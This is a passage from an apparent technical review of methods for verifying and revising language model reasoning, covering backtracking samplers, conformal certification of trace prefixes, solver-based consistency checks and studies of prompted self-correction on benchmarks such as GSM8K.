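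The method needs a final reward, a function that scores complete answers. In the simplest case, it gives 1 to a valid answer and 0 to an invalid one. The method then aims to sample valid answers in the same proportions in which the language model would write them. The ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that the model will reach a valid answer if it continues from there. Computing this exactly is usually impractical, so the process verifier estimates it.

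One example uses strings made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. The model picks each letter with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. All valid strings should therefore be equally likely. Suppose the verifier's score is correct except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*.

A system without backtracking chooses each letter in proportion to the model's probability multiplied by the verifier's score. It never picks c, and the odds of a against b are 1.1 to 1, so it picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This error hardly matters for one letter, but over 100 letters it makes the string of all a's about 105 times as likely as it should be, and the string of all b's about 130 times less likely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to the bias times the square root of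 the length, until it reaches a constant.

In another example, the verifier's estimate always describes the answer as it was one step earlier. It doesn't help the system choose the next step, but it can show that the previous step was bad, which is information that a system that only moves forward cannot use.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues call their method VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats partial answers as a tree. The empty answer is the root, each partial answer branches into its possible one-step extensions, and complete answers are the leaves. VGB starts at the root and repeats these steps:

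1. With probability one half, stay at the current partial answer. This pause is a technical device that ensures the walk settles into stable long-run proportions.
2. Otherwise, give each possible extension a weight equal to the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the extended answer.
3. Give backing up by one step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current answer.
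4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.

VGB can't back up from the root or extend a complete answer. In the version that the main theorem covers, VGB stops after a fixed number of steps and returns the answer if it is complete. If not, it runs again.

Suppose VGB is partway through a string of a's and b's whose correct score is v. Adding another a or b raises the correct score to 1.5v, because there is one fewer chance of failure. The model gives each letter a probability of one third, so the weight for adding b is 0.5v, and the 10% bias raises the weight for adding a to 0.55v. If the current string ends in b, the weight for backing up is v, and VGB backs up in 48.8% of its moves. If it ends in a, the bias raises that weight to 1.1v, and VGB backs up in 51.2% of its moves. The bias therefore makes the walk both add and remove a's too often.

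In the long run, these effects cancel exactly for complete answers. The walk crosses the link between a partial answer and its extension equally often in both directions, with a frequency proportional to the model's probability of writing the longer answer times that answer's score. A complete answer has only one link, so how often the walk visits it depends only on the model's probability of writing it and the final reward. The scores of partial answers affect how quickly the walk reaches these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

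### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem requires the final reward to be exact. It also requires the score of every partial answer to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct value, in either direction. In the three-letter example, ε is 0.1. Let H be the number of steps in a complete answer and δ the acceptable distance from the correct distribution. VGB then needs about

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

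steps, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. At that point it has a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H) of being at a complete answer. If it is, the probability it gives to any set of answers differs from the correct probability by at most δ.

A run may end at a partial answer, so the system may need a number of runs proportional to H, for a total of about H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces this to about H². By comparison, in the three-letter example, a system that writes whole strings of 32 letters and discards the invalid ones needs about 430,000 attempts on average to get a valid string, and that number grows exponentially with the length.

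The exact final reward corrects any errors the process verifier makes. For a computer program, this reward might come from running tests, and for a string that must not contain the letter c, it might come from scanning the string. When a language model writes the answer, the reward is external feedback, so the theorem does not cover a model that has only its own judgement. If the reward accepts flawed solutions, VGB will also return them. Without an exact reward, VGB is not guaranteed to reach the correct distribution, but the verifier's errors still do not multiply along the length of the answer.

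A bound on every score is hard to ensure when the verifier has learned from examples. The second theorem requires only that the scores be accurate on average. For beginnings of any given length, taken from answers drawn from the correct distribution, the ratio of estimated to correct score and its inverse must each average at most 1 + ε. The final reward does not have to be exact.

The guarantee is weaker in return. Apart from a share δ of the answers drawn from the correct distribution, VGB gives each answer at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its proper probability. With 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, an answer could still be about 58,000 times too rare. This worst-case factor grows in proportion to length rather than exponentially, but the bound is far from a guarantee of the right answer. The proof also allows for many more steps, a number that grows as H⁵. Some assumptions that look just as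 natural are too weak. For example, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee if the scores are accurate only on average over the model's own unfiltered text.

### Tests on bracket strings and code

The researchers first tested VGB on the three-letter problem with a trained verifier. VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than the method without backtracking, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer.

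They then trained a small language model to write strings of 32 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. In the training data, 80% of the brackets were square and 20% round. The model completed typical strings almost perfectly but did much worse on strings that began with many round brackets. The researchers took one such beginning, 16 round brackets long, and trained a verifier on 10,000 of the model's completions of it. They compared VGB with many settings of two methods that generate several short continuations and keep one. None of the settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety of correct answers.

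The code test used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to write test cases for a simple Python function. A final exact check ensured that only valid answers counted, so the comparison concerned only how those answers were distributed. VGB's error on the lengths of the test cases was 69.8, compared with 92.2 without backtracking. The two methods had about the same results for the types of object in the test cases and the share of distinct answers.

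These tests support the claim that backtracking keeps small errors from distorting the mix of answers. They do not show that VGB helps a large model solve hard problems, and in most of the tests VGB needed more computation than the simpler methods. The researchers' program also stopped as soon as it reached a complete answer instead of running for the number of steps in the theorem. This saves time but can bias the results, so the proof does not fully apply to their program.

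### Certifying the beginning of a trace

A reviewer may only need to determine how much of a trace it can safely keep. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method that keeps the beginning of a trace and limits the probability that this part contains an error. CROP works with any process verifier or other function that gives each step a risk score.

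CROP needs a set of n traces in which someone has already marked the wrong steps. For any threshold, it keeps the steps of each trace up to the first one whose score is above the threshold, then counts the number of traces, F, that have an error in the steps kept. CROP chooses the highest threshold at which (F + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the acceptable risk. With 99 traces and a risk of 5%, at most 4 traces may have such an error. With fewer than 19 traces, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, so CROP keeps nothing.

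In one example, the problem was to find the percentage of water-type cards in a collection that started with 90 cards, lost 8 and gained 14. The trace's first two steps were correct, but the third left out the lost cards, giving a new total of 90 + 14 = 104. That step's risk score was 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. The repaired trace reached the correct total of 96 cards and the correct answer of 33%.

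The proof depends on the fact that raising the threshold can only lengthen the part of a trace that CROP keeps, so an error kept at one threshold is also kept at any higher one. With 99 marked traces and one new trace, at most 5 of the 100 can fail if the new one does. If the new trace is no more likely than any of the others to be among those 5, its probability of failure is at most 5%. This assumption, called exchangeability, holds, for example, if all the traces come from the same model, instructions and mix of problems, and have their errors marked by the same method.

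The guarantee holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but CROP then keeps fewer steps. The 5% limit is an average over new traces and over possible sets of marked traces, and does not apply to each trace separately. If 10% of the problems are hard and CROP fails on 32% of those, it can still meet the limit by failing on only 2% of the rest. The guarantee also covers only marked errors, so if another language model did the marking, any errors it missed do not count.

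Cheung and colleagues compared CROP, at a risk of 5%, with a method that either keeps or rejects the whole trace. On arithmetic problems, CROP kept 97.2% of steps and the other method kept 95.8%. On school mathematics problems, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Keeping the certified steps also improved later repairs on most of the six problem sets, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

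### What remains to be measured

Using these theorems requires measuring their quantities for a particular system, and the measurements may not carry over to new problems. In a test where one model saw another's solutions, Reitich measured repair and damage rates on generated arithmetic problems and used those rates to predict accuracy on other problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty as the original ones. It rose to 7.1 points when the new problems were all at a single difficulty level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

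For repeated checks, Han shows that two verdicts on each of a model's wrong answers are enough to estimate how strongly the verdicts depend on each other. The errors must be the model's own, since planted ones may be easier or harder for it to notice. Finding complete blind spots takes many more verdicts. In simulated data, five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty could. This matters because only errors that always pass permanently limit reliability. Han has not yet applied the method to real models.

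Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces process verifiers accurate enough for their theorems. CROP's guarantee requires the marked traces to keep resembling those that arise in use. A new model, changed instructions or a different mix of questions can break that assumption, and the system would then need newly marked traces to restore the guarantee.

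## Experiments that check a trace for contradictions by program

Either people or a language model can supply the rules a program needs to check a model's statements for contradictions. In experiments, these checks have made models' statements much more consistent, but their effect on accuracy has ranged from large gains to small losses.

### Repairing conflicting answers

Language models often contradict themselves when they answer related questions. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked a question-answering model called Macaw thousands of yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, but also that a pine is a vertebrate.

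To repair such conflicts, the researchers used a weighted satisfiability solver. An ordinary solver needs every clause to hold. A weighted solver gives each clause a penalty for failing and looks for the true and false values with the lowest total penalty. In BeliefBank, changing one of the model's answers costs an amount based on the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs the weight of that rule. The solver therefore minimises

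(confidence in the answers it changes) + (weights of the rules it breaks).

Suppose the model labels a pine as a tree (confidence 0.9), a plant (0.8) and a vertebrate (0.9). There are two rules, each with a weight of 1: every tree is a plant, and nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate.

| Statements kept as true | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, plant, vertebrate | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
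| Tree, plant | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tree, vertebrate | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Vertebrate | 0.8 + 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 |

The other four combinations have a penalty of at least 1.8, so the solver drops "vertebrate". The model was less confident about "plant", but dropping it would also mean dropping "tree" or breaking the rule about trees. BeliefBank made the same choice for the pine.

The solver can also make a right answer wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but BeliefBank changed this to "a rat is a cat". Rats have tails, and the model had said that they catch mice, so several weak rules supported the change. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule against it.

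The repairs raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from about 72% to about 95%, and the F1 score for identifying true statements from 69.3% to 85.8%. Before the repairs, Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but nearly half of everything it accepted was false, including "a poodle is a bathroom". Rules about what a thing cannot be were well suited to removing such errors.

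BeliefBank relied on 2,612 rules that people had selected from existing databases. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced these rules with a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one example from the paper's system, ConCoRD, the first model's most likely answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the next most likely, Kabul. On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83.1% to 91.4% for the smaller of two Macaw models, compared with 86.2% when it used the hand-collected rules.

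In a third system, REFLEX, the model supplies its own rules. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, asked a model to give reasons for each possible answer, then reasons for those reasons, and to judge whether each statement was true and each inference valid. When asked whether giraffes or spiders give live birth, the model accepted both answers, with more confidence in spiders. But it also accepted that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. After the solver resolved the conflicts, the system chose the giraffe.

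Across three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to 96–97% but changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% involved a false statement that the solver failed to correct. For example, the model assigned high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the conclusion that deltas always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that answer to fit the two statements.

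*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trains the model to follow the same kind of rules, so the model needs no solver when answering. The paper reports better consistency and factual accuracy than ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions.

Other systems use the solver to find the conflict and leave the repair to the language model. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) asked models sets of about five questions on the same facts, such as a meeting schedule. The system translates each answer into a formula, and a solver checks it against the facts and the earlier answers. If the answer conflicts with any of these, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of statements that cannot all be true, much like de Kleer's nogoods. The model then revises its latest answer or withdraws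 an earlier one.

For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of consistent sets from 56% to 94%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, but asking the model to reason in writing, without a solver, raised it to 84%. Much of the gain in consistency required no real repair. Averaged over five models, replacing conflicting answers with "unknown", which commits the model to nothing, raised consistency from 52% to 84%, while repair guided by the core raised it to 91%. The paper also reports that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with so many replacements.

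An unsatisfiable core can also expose a bad translation. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a model translates a puzzle into formal rules and a solver looks for a solution. If none exists, the system gives the model a minimal set of conflicting rules to compare with the puzzle's text. The check doesn't need a known answer, but it misses mistranslations that still have a solution.

### Checking one trace against itself

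A single trace gives a program fewer statements to compare. Hegde tested how much a program could determine from one. The experiment used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The model, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, answered 367 questions (27.8%) correctly at the first attempt.

The program reads the equations in a trace and computes four signals:

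- Equation validity: the share of the equations that are true.
- Value overlap: how well the numbers in the trace match those in the question.
- Goal engagement: whether the trace computes the quantity the question asks for.
- Coherence: whether each step uses only numbers from the question or from earlier steps.

A classifier combines these signals with the wording of the trace to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. It was trained on traces that Hegde had marked using known answers, but it can evaluate a new trace without a known answer.

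Hegde measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The classifier reached 0.741, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An early version's performance was overstated because it used the number of steps in the reference solution, which would not be available in real use, so Hegde removed that input.

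The main obstacle was that 67.1% of wrong traces contained no false equation. Among the model's failures on the training questions, 23.8% followed a wrong plan and 23.7% misread the question, but the arithmetic was sound in both groups. On the test questions used for comparison, the classifier flagged traces with a wrong plan less often than correct traces (12% versus 18.3%).

One of the test questions concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn? The model wrote:

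1. 16 × 3 = 48
2. 48 − 3 = 45
3. 45 − 4 = 41
4. 2 × 41 = 82

The correct answer is 18 dollars, because 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs. The mistake is the first multiplication, which the problem doesn't call for. But all four equations are true, the trace uses every number in the question, each step builds on known values, and the result is an amount of money. The classifier gave the trace a 0.581 probability of being wrong, below its threshold of 0.683, so it did not flag it. A checker with a rule that nobody can sell 41 eggs out of 16 could reject the trace, but none of the four signals contains such a rule.

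### Testing a trace on a changed question

To find such errors, Hegde built a probe that compares the trace with the model's behaviour on a slightly different question. It first turns the trace into a small program by replacing its numbers with variables. For the eggs, the program is

price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked),

which gives 2 × (16 × 3 − 3 − 4) = 82. The probe then changes one number, runs the program to get a prediction, and asks the model the changed question. If the model's answer matches the prediction, the probe supports the trace. Otherwise, it refutes the trace.

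| Change to the question | Program's prediction | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises from 2 to 5 dollars | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Ducks lay 32 eggs instead of 16 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both changes refute the trace without using the correct answer in the last column. But the model's new answers are also wrong, so the mismatches partly reflect its general unreliability.

The probe can test a question only if the trace uses a number that appears exactly once in the question. The probe replaces that number with one that does not already appear in the question. The changed question must still make sense, and the program's result must change. These conditions held for 937 questions (71%), and in 847 of those the probe could also read the model's first answer.

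| Verdict | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

The probe refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces. It refuted 81.4% of those with a wrong plan or a misread question, so it caught many errors that the classifier missed. Combining the probe with the classifier raised AUROC from 0.740 to 0.773 on these questions, but Hegde treats this result as exploratory because she had tried several ways of combining them on the test data.

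The probe also refuted 122 of the 268 right traces, or 45.5%. The model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so it often gave a wrong answer where a sound trace had predicted the correct one. Support is stronger evidence because it requires the prediction and the model's answer to agree. Hegde therefore used support to favour an answer, but did not use refutation to reject one.

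The probe can also support a wrong trace. If the model applies the same bad plan to both questions, its second answer will match the program's prediction. This happened with some of the 95 wrong traces that the probe supported. A stronger model might answer the changed questions more reliably, which would reduce false refutations. But if its remaining errors were more systematic, the probe would support more wrong traces. Tan and colleagues' findings on repeated errors make this a concern.

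### Why detecting more errors did not raise accuracy

Hegde next had the model retry the 540 test questions whose traces the classifier had flagged. For each retry, the system tried to identify the type of error and chose worked examples to match. The original answers were wrong on 473 of these questions and right on 67. The retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but turned 50 of the right ones wrong (74.6%), for a net gain of 8 correct answers.

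By the break-even rule, retries at these rates would help only if at least 85.9% of flagged answers were wrong. The actual share was 87.6%, barely above that threshold. The probe did slightly better when Hegde used it to choose between the first answer and the retry, which gave 382 correct answers (29.0%), compared with 367 at the first attempt. This gain is not statistically significant, because a difference at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if the policy had no effect. No other policy did better. The probe's evidence determined the choice on only 90 questions.

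A perfect detector with the same number of retries and the same repair rate would have gained about 66 questions. If it flagged all 952 first answers that the system did not count as correct, it would have gained about 117. Both figures are rough estimates. Raising the repair rate could help more. Repairing half of the wrong answers that the existing classifier flagged would have gained about 187.

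The repair rate was low partly because most wrong traces had little worth keeping. At most about 16% of the failures contained correct steps followed by a false equation. In the rest, either the first equation was false or none were, so the program could not identify correct opening steps to keep. To retry, the model had to solve the whole problem again, right after failing it.

Hegde tested only LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is far weaker than current models, on one set of questions. The break-even rule applies to any model, and any model can follow a wrong plan with correct arithmetic. But the share of wrong traces without a false equation, the repair rate and the damage rate could be very different for another model, so repair may not be the main obstacle there. The program would also need changes for models that correct themselves as they write, because it counts the withdrawn equation in "12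 × 4 = 46 … no, 48" as an error.

### Translating traces with a language model's help

Some systems use a language model to supply the rules and judgements that a calculator lacks. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a trace into a formal sequence of steps, each listing the earlier statements it depends on. A program repeats the calculations and checks that no step relies on a later one. It also checks any condition written as a formula, such as "the robot never enters this square". A language model judges the inferences and conditions that remain in words. If a check fails, the system sends the original model the failed step and the reason it failed, and the model revises its solution. This can happen up to five times.

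The translation could hide an error, because a translator that sees the trace might leave out a condition in the question that the trace breaks. VeryTrace therefore extracts the facts and conditions from the question first, without seeing the trace. Combining the two stages lowered success on a set of robot planning tasks from 94.7% to 88.4%, but made little difference on questions about family relations.

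Zhong and colleagues tested three models on robot planning, family relations, and 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The table shows each model's accuracy with and without VeryTrace.

| Model that wrote the solution | Mathematics | Planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% → 26.7% | 8.7% → 36.3% | 36.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 53.3% → 80.0% | 40.0% → 78.0% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
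| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 83.3% → 90.0% | 60.3% → 89.3% | 36.0% → 70.0% |

In every case, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did the translation and judged the steps. The first two models therefore received feedback from another model that was much better at the mathematics problems. Only the last row is close to self-review, because the same model wrote and checked the solutions, with help from a program. Its gain in mathematics was two problems out of 30. On family relations, it did no better than the 70.3% reached by having the model write and answer its own checking questions.

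The program contributed less than these gains suggest. When Zhong and colleagues replaced its checks of calculations and conditions with the language model's judgement, average success in planning fell only from about 90% to 87%, still far above the model's 60% without VeryTrace. Much of the benefit in planning must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as writing out explicit steps, judging them separately and allowing several revisions. In mathematics, accuracy fell back to 83.3%, but that is again a difference of two problems. With family relations, the program could handle fewer than 3% of the checks on calculations and fewer than 1% of those on conditions.

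VeryTrace also makes errors when it is used only to accept or reject solutions. On a separate set of solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

Checking each step before the model writes the next can prevent later steps from building on an error. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model state each step's premises, its conclusion, and any background knowledge it needs, such as "a father is a parent". A language model translates these into formulas, and a solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If this produces a contradiction, the conclusion follows. A language model also judges whether the premises come from the question and whether the background knowledge is acceptable. If a step's combined score is too low, or lowers the average too far, the system discards the step,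 tells the model what failed, and asks it to try again.

Averaged over eight sets of reasoning questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems with explicit facts and rules, its accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. But accuracy did not always improve when more steps passed the checks. On LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed verification fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed fell from 76% to 28%, while its accuracy went from 79% to 78%. A step that passes may still rest on a bad translation or not help answer the question.

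## Experiments that ask a model to revise its finished answer

The most direct way to test self-review is to ask a language model to check an answer it has finished. Most experiments prompt the model three times, first for an answer, then for a criticism of that answer, and finally for a new answer that takes the criticism into account. Some skip the criticism and prompt for a revision straight away. No program checks the steps, so the result depends on the model's judgement and on the wording of the prompts.

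*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early success. The researchers had one model criticise and revise its work up to four times, with all its earlier drafts and comments in the context. Their prompts included examples of comments that pointed to a specific fault and suggested a remedy. For instance, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It commented that the loop was slow, suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, and rewrote the program to use it.

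Revision helped most on tasks where almost any draft can be improved. When judges compared GPT-4's first and revised replies in a dialogue, they preferred the revised one 74.6% of the time. Revision also raised the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the criticism step, in which ChatGPT said "everything looks good" about its own mathematics in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

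### Revision without the correct answer

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of reasoning questions. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. The other models answered 200 randomly chosen questions from each of these two sets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. A typical second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before revision and after one and two rounds.

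| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 | 26 → 25 → 25 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 | 49 → 49 → 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 | not tested |

Revision never raised a score above its starting point. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4 Turbo's drop of three questions between its first and final scores on GSM8K. Others are very large. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers in the first round.

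On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to 74.7% of the problems and changed about 334 answers. It changed about 16 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 out of 200 to 178. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 ended with about 415 fewer correct answers than it started with.

In one example, GPT-3.5 successfully repaired its answer to a problem about the cost of gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests. The host needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come, and each bag costs 2 dollars. The model first removed the absent quarter, leaving 12 guests, and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags and 18 dollars. On review, it corrected the double counting and got 24 dollars. But the same review prompt also led it to report a mistake in a correct calculation of yogurt spending.

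Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. They add that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking a model to find problems in its answer may lead it to switch from the right option to a plausible wrong one.

### How earlier studies overstated the gain

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same sets of questions. Huang and colleagues found that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model tried again only if its answer was wrong. The damage rate was therefore zero by design, because the model never revised a right answer.

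When an experiment uses the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, even random guessing can look like self-correction. Suppose a model answers 76 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and each time an answer is rejected, it picks one of the untried options at random. In the first round, it has a one-in-three chance on each of the 24 remaining questions and gets 8 right on average. In the second, it has a one-in-two chance on each of the other 16 and gets another 8 right on average. Its score rises from 76% to 92% without any reasoning about what went wrong. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answers determined when it stopped, but fell to 41.8% when they didn't.

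Another problem is unequal computation. One round of criticism and revision requires three calls to the model, and two rounds require five. An experimenter could use the same number of calls to generate separate answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses per problem reached 83.0%, but a vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. The debate had looked useful because earlier work compared it with a vote among only three answers, which scored 82.5%. Without a baseline that uses equal computation, an apparent gain from review may come only from generating more responses.

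A weak first prompt can also leave room for revision to improve the answer. In one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, the model had to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make this requirement clear. In the criticism step, the model then had to identify the missing concepts. In the original experiment, revision raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts included 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

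### When correction does work

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no fair demonstration that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They identified three conditions under which correction does work:

- **Reliable external feedback.** In Self-Debug, a model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model uses the result to fix the code.
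- **Large-scale training.** The developers of SelFee trained Llama models on 178,000 examples of feedback written by ChatGPT.
- **Answers that are easy to check.** If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. Chain-of-Verification uses this approach.

The survey's explanation is that models can usually revise an answer when they receive good feedback, but have difficulty producing that feedback themselves. It also warns against giving a model information during review that it didn't have during its first attempt. For example, a model that can search the web while checking its answer should also be able to search while writing it, because otherwise the experiment compares answers written with and without a search engine.

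Later experiments support the condition that answers be easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on satisfiability problems, where a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. The models also answered open-ended puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

| Model | Satisfiability | Hard puzzles | Expert questions |
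|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The last row combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for satisfiability and the puzzles, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the expert questions. The study did not compare revision with majority voting, so some of these gains may come from having another attempt. But on the satisfiability problems, the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, which suggests that it was checking its answers and not just replacing them.

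The pattern was different on the expert questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, but at these rates revision would lower the score of any model that started above about 37%.

### Broader tests of prompted revision

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports more favourable results than Huang and colleagues do. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, tests eleven correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. Averaged over several models, the Self-Refine method added 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on competition mathematics and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points.

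The largest gain may be partly due to poor first answers. The average starting score on GPQA was 18.6%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, the usual format of these questions. The results also don't include a comparison with voting among separate answers. On competition mathematics, a single answer took 791 tokens on average and was right 68.5% of the time, while Chain-of-Verification took 2,019 tokens and reached 75.0%. The extra tokens would have been enough to generate at least one more separate answer.

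The benchmark also counts corrections and new errors separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On three difficult sets of questions, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of the model's wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, review raises accuracy if the model's initial score is below about 84%. These results are much better than those Huang and colleagues found in older models.

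Most of these questions have one correct answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) instead used an open-ended task with clear rules. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting price for the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Each new question had to contain a similar trap, have a single right answer, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged the questions, and any one of them could reject a question.

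Only 23% of the questions passed at first. The models then received the failed questions, wrote advice to themselves about what had gone wrong, and tried again. The pass rate rose to 44%. But the models retried only questions that the judges had rejected, so revision could not spoil one that had passed. Using the correct answer gave the earlier studies the same advantage. If each retry had succeeded as often as a first attempt, the pass rate would have reached 41%.

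Other results also suggest that the models gained mostly from a second chance. A plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, although advice that explained the failure did somewhat better. When a retry failed, it failed for the same kind of reason 85% of the time, but Weatherhead and colleagues would expect 75% by chance, given how common some faults were. In one case, the model o4-mini offered a riddle about lily pads and wrongly claimed that it was not part of the test. It offered the same riddle on the second attempt, with the same justification. The scores are somewhat uncertain because human reviewers agreed only moderately with the judges.

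### Models that already check themselves

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, often checking and correcting their work as they go. An additional review therefore has to catch errors the model missed during those checks. In the open-ended test, the reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other models did.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if another model, GPT-4.1, judges that it meets all of them. In one version of the test, the model could revise its first answer up to four times without guidance. In another, it was told after each turn which criteria it had failed.

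| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
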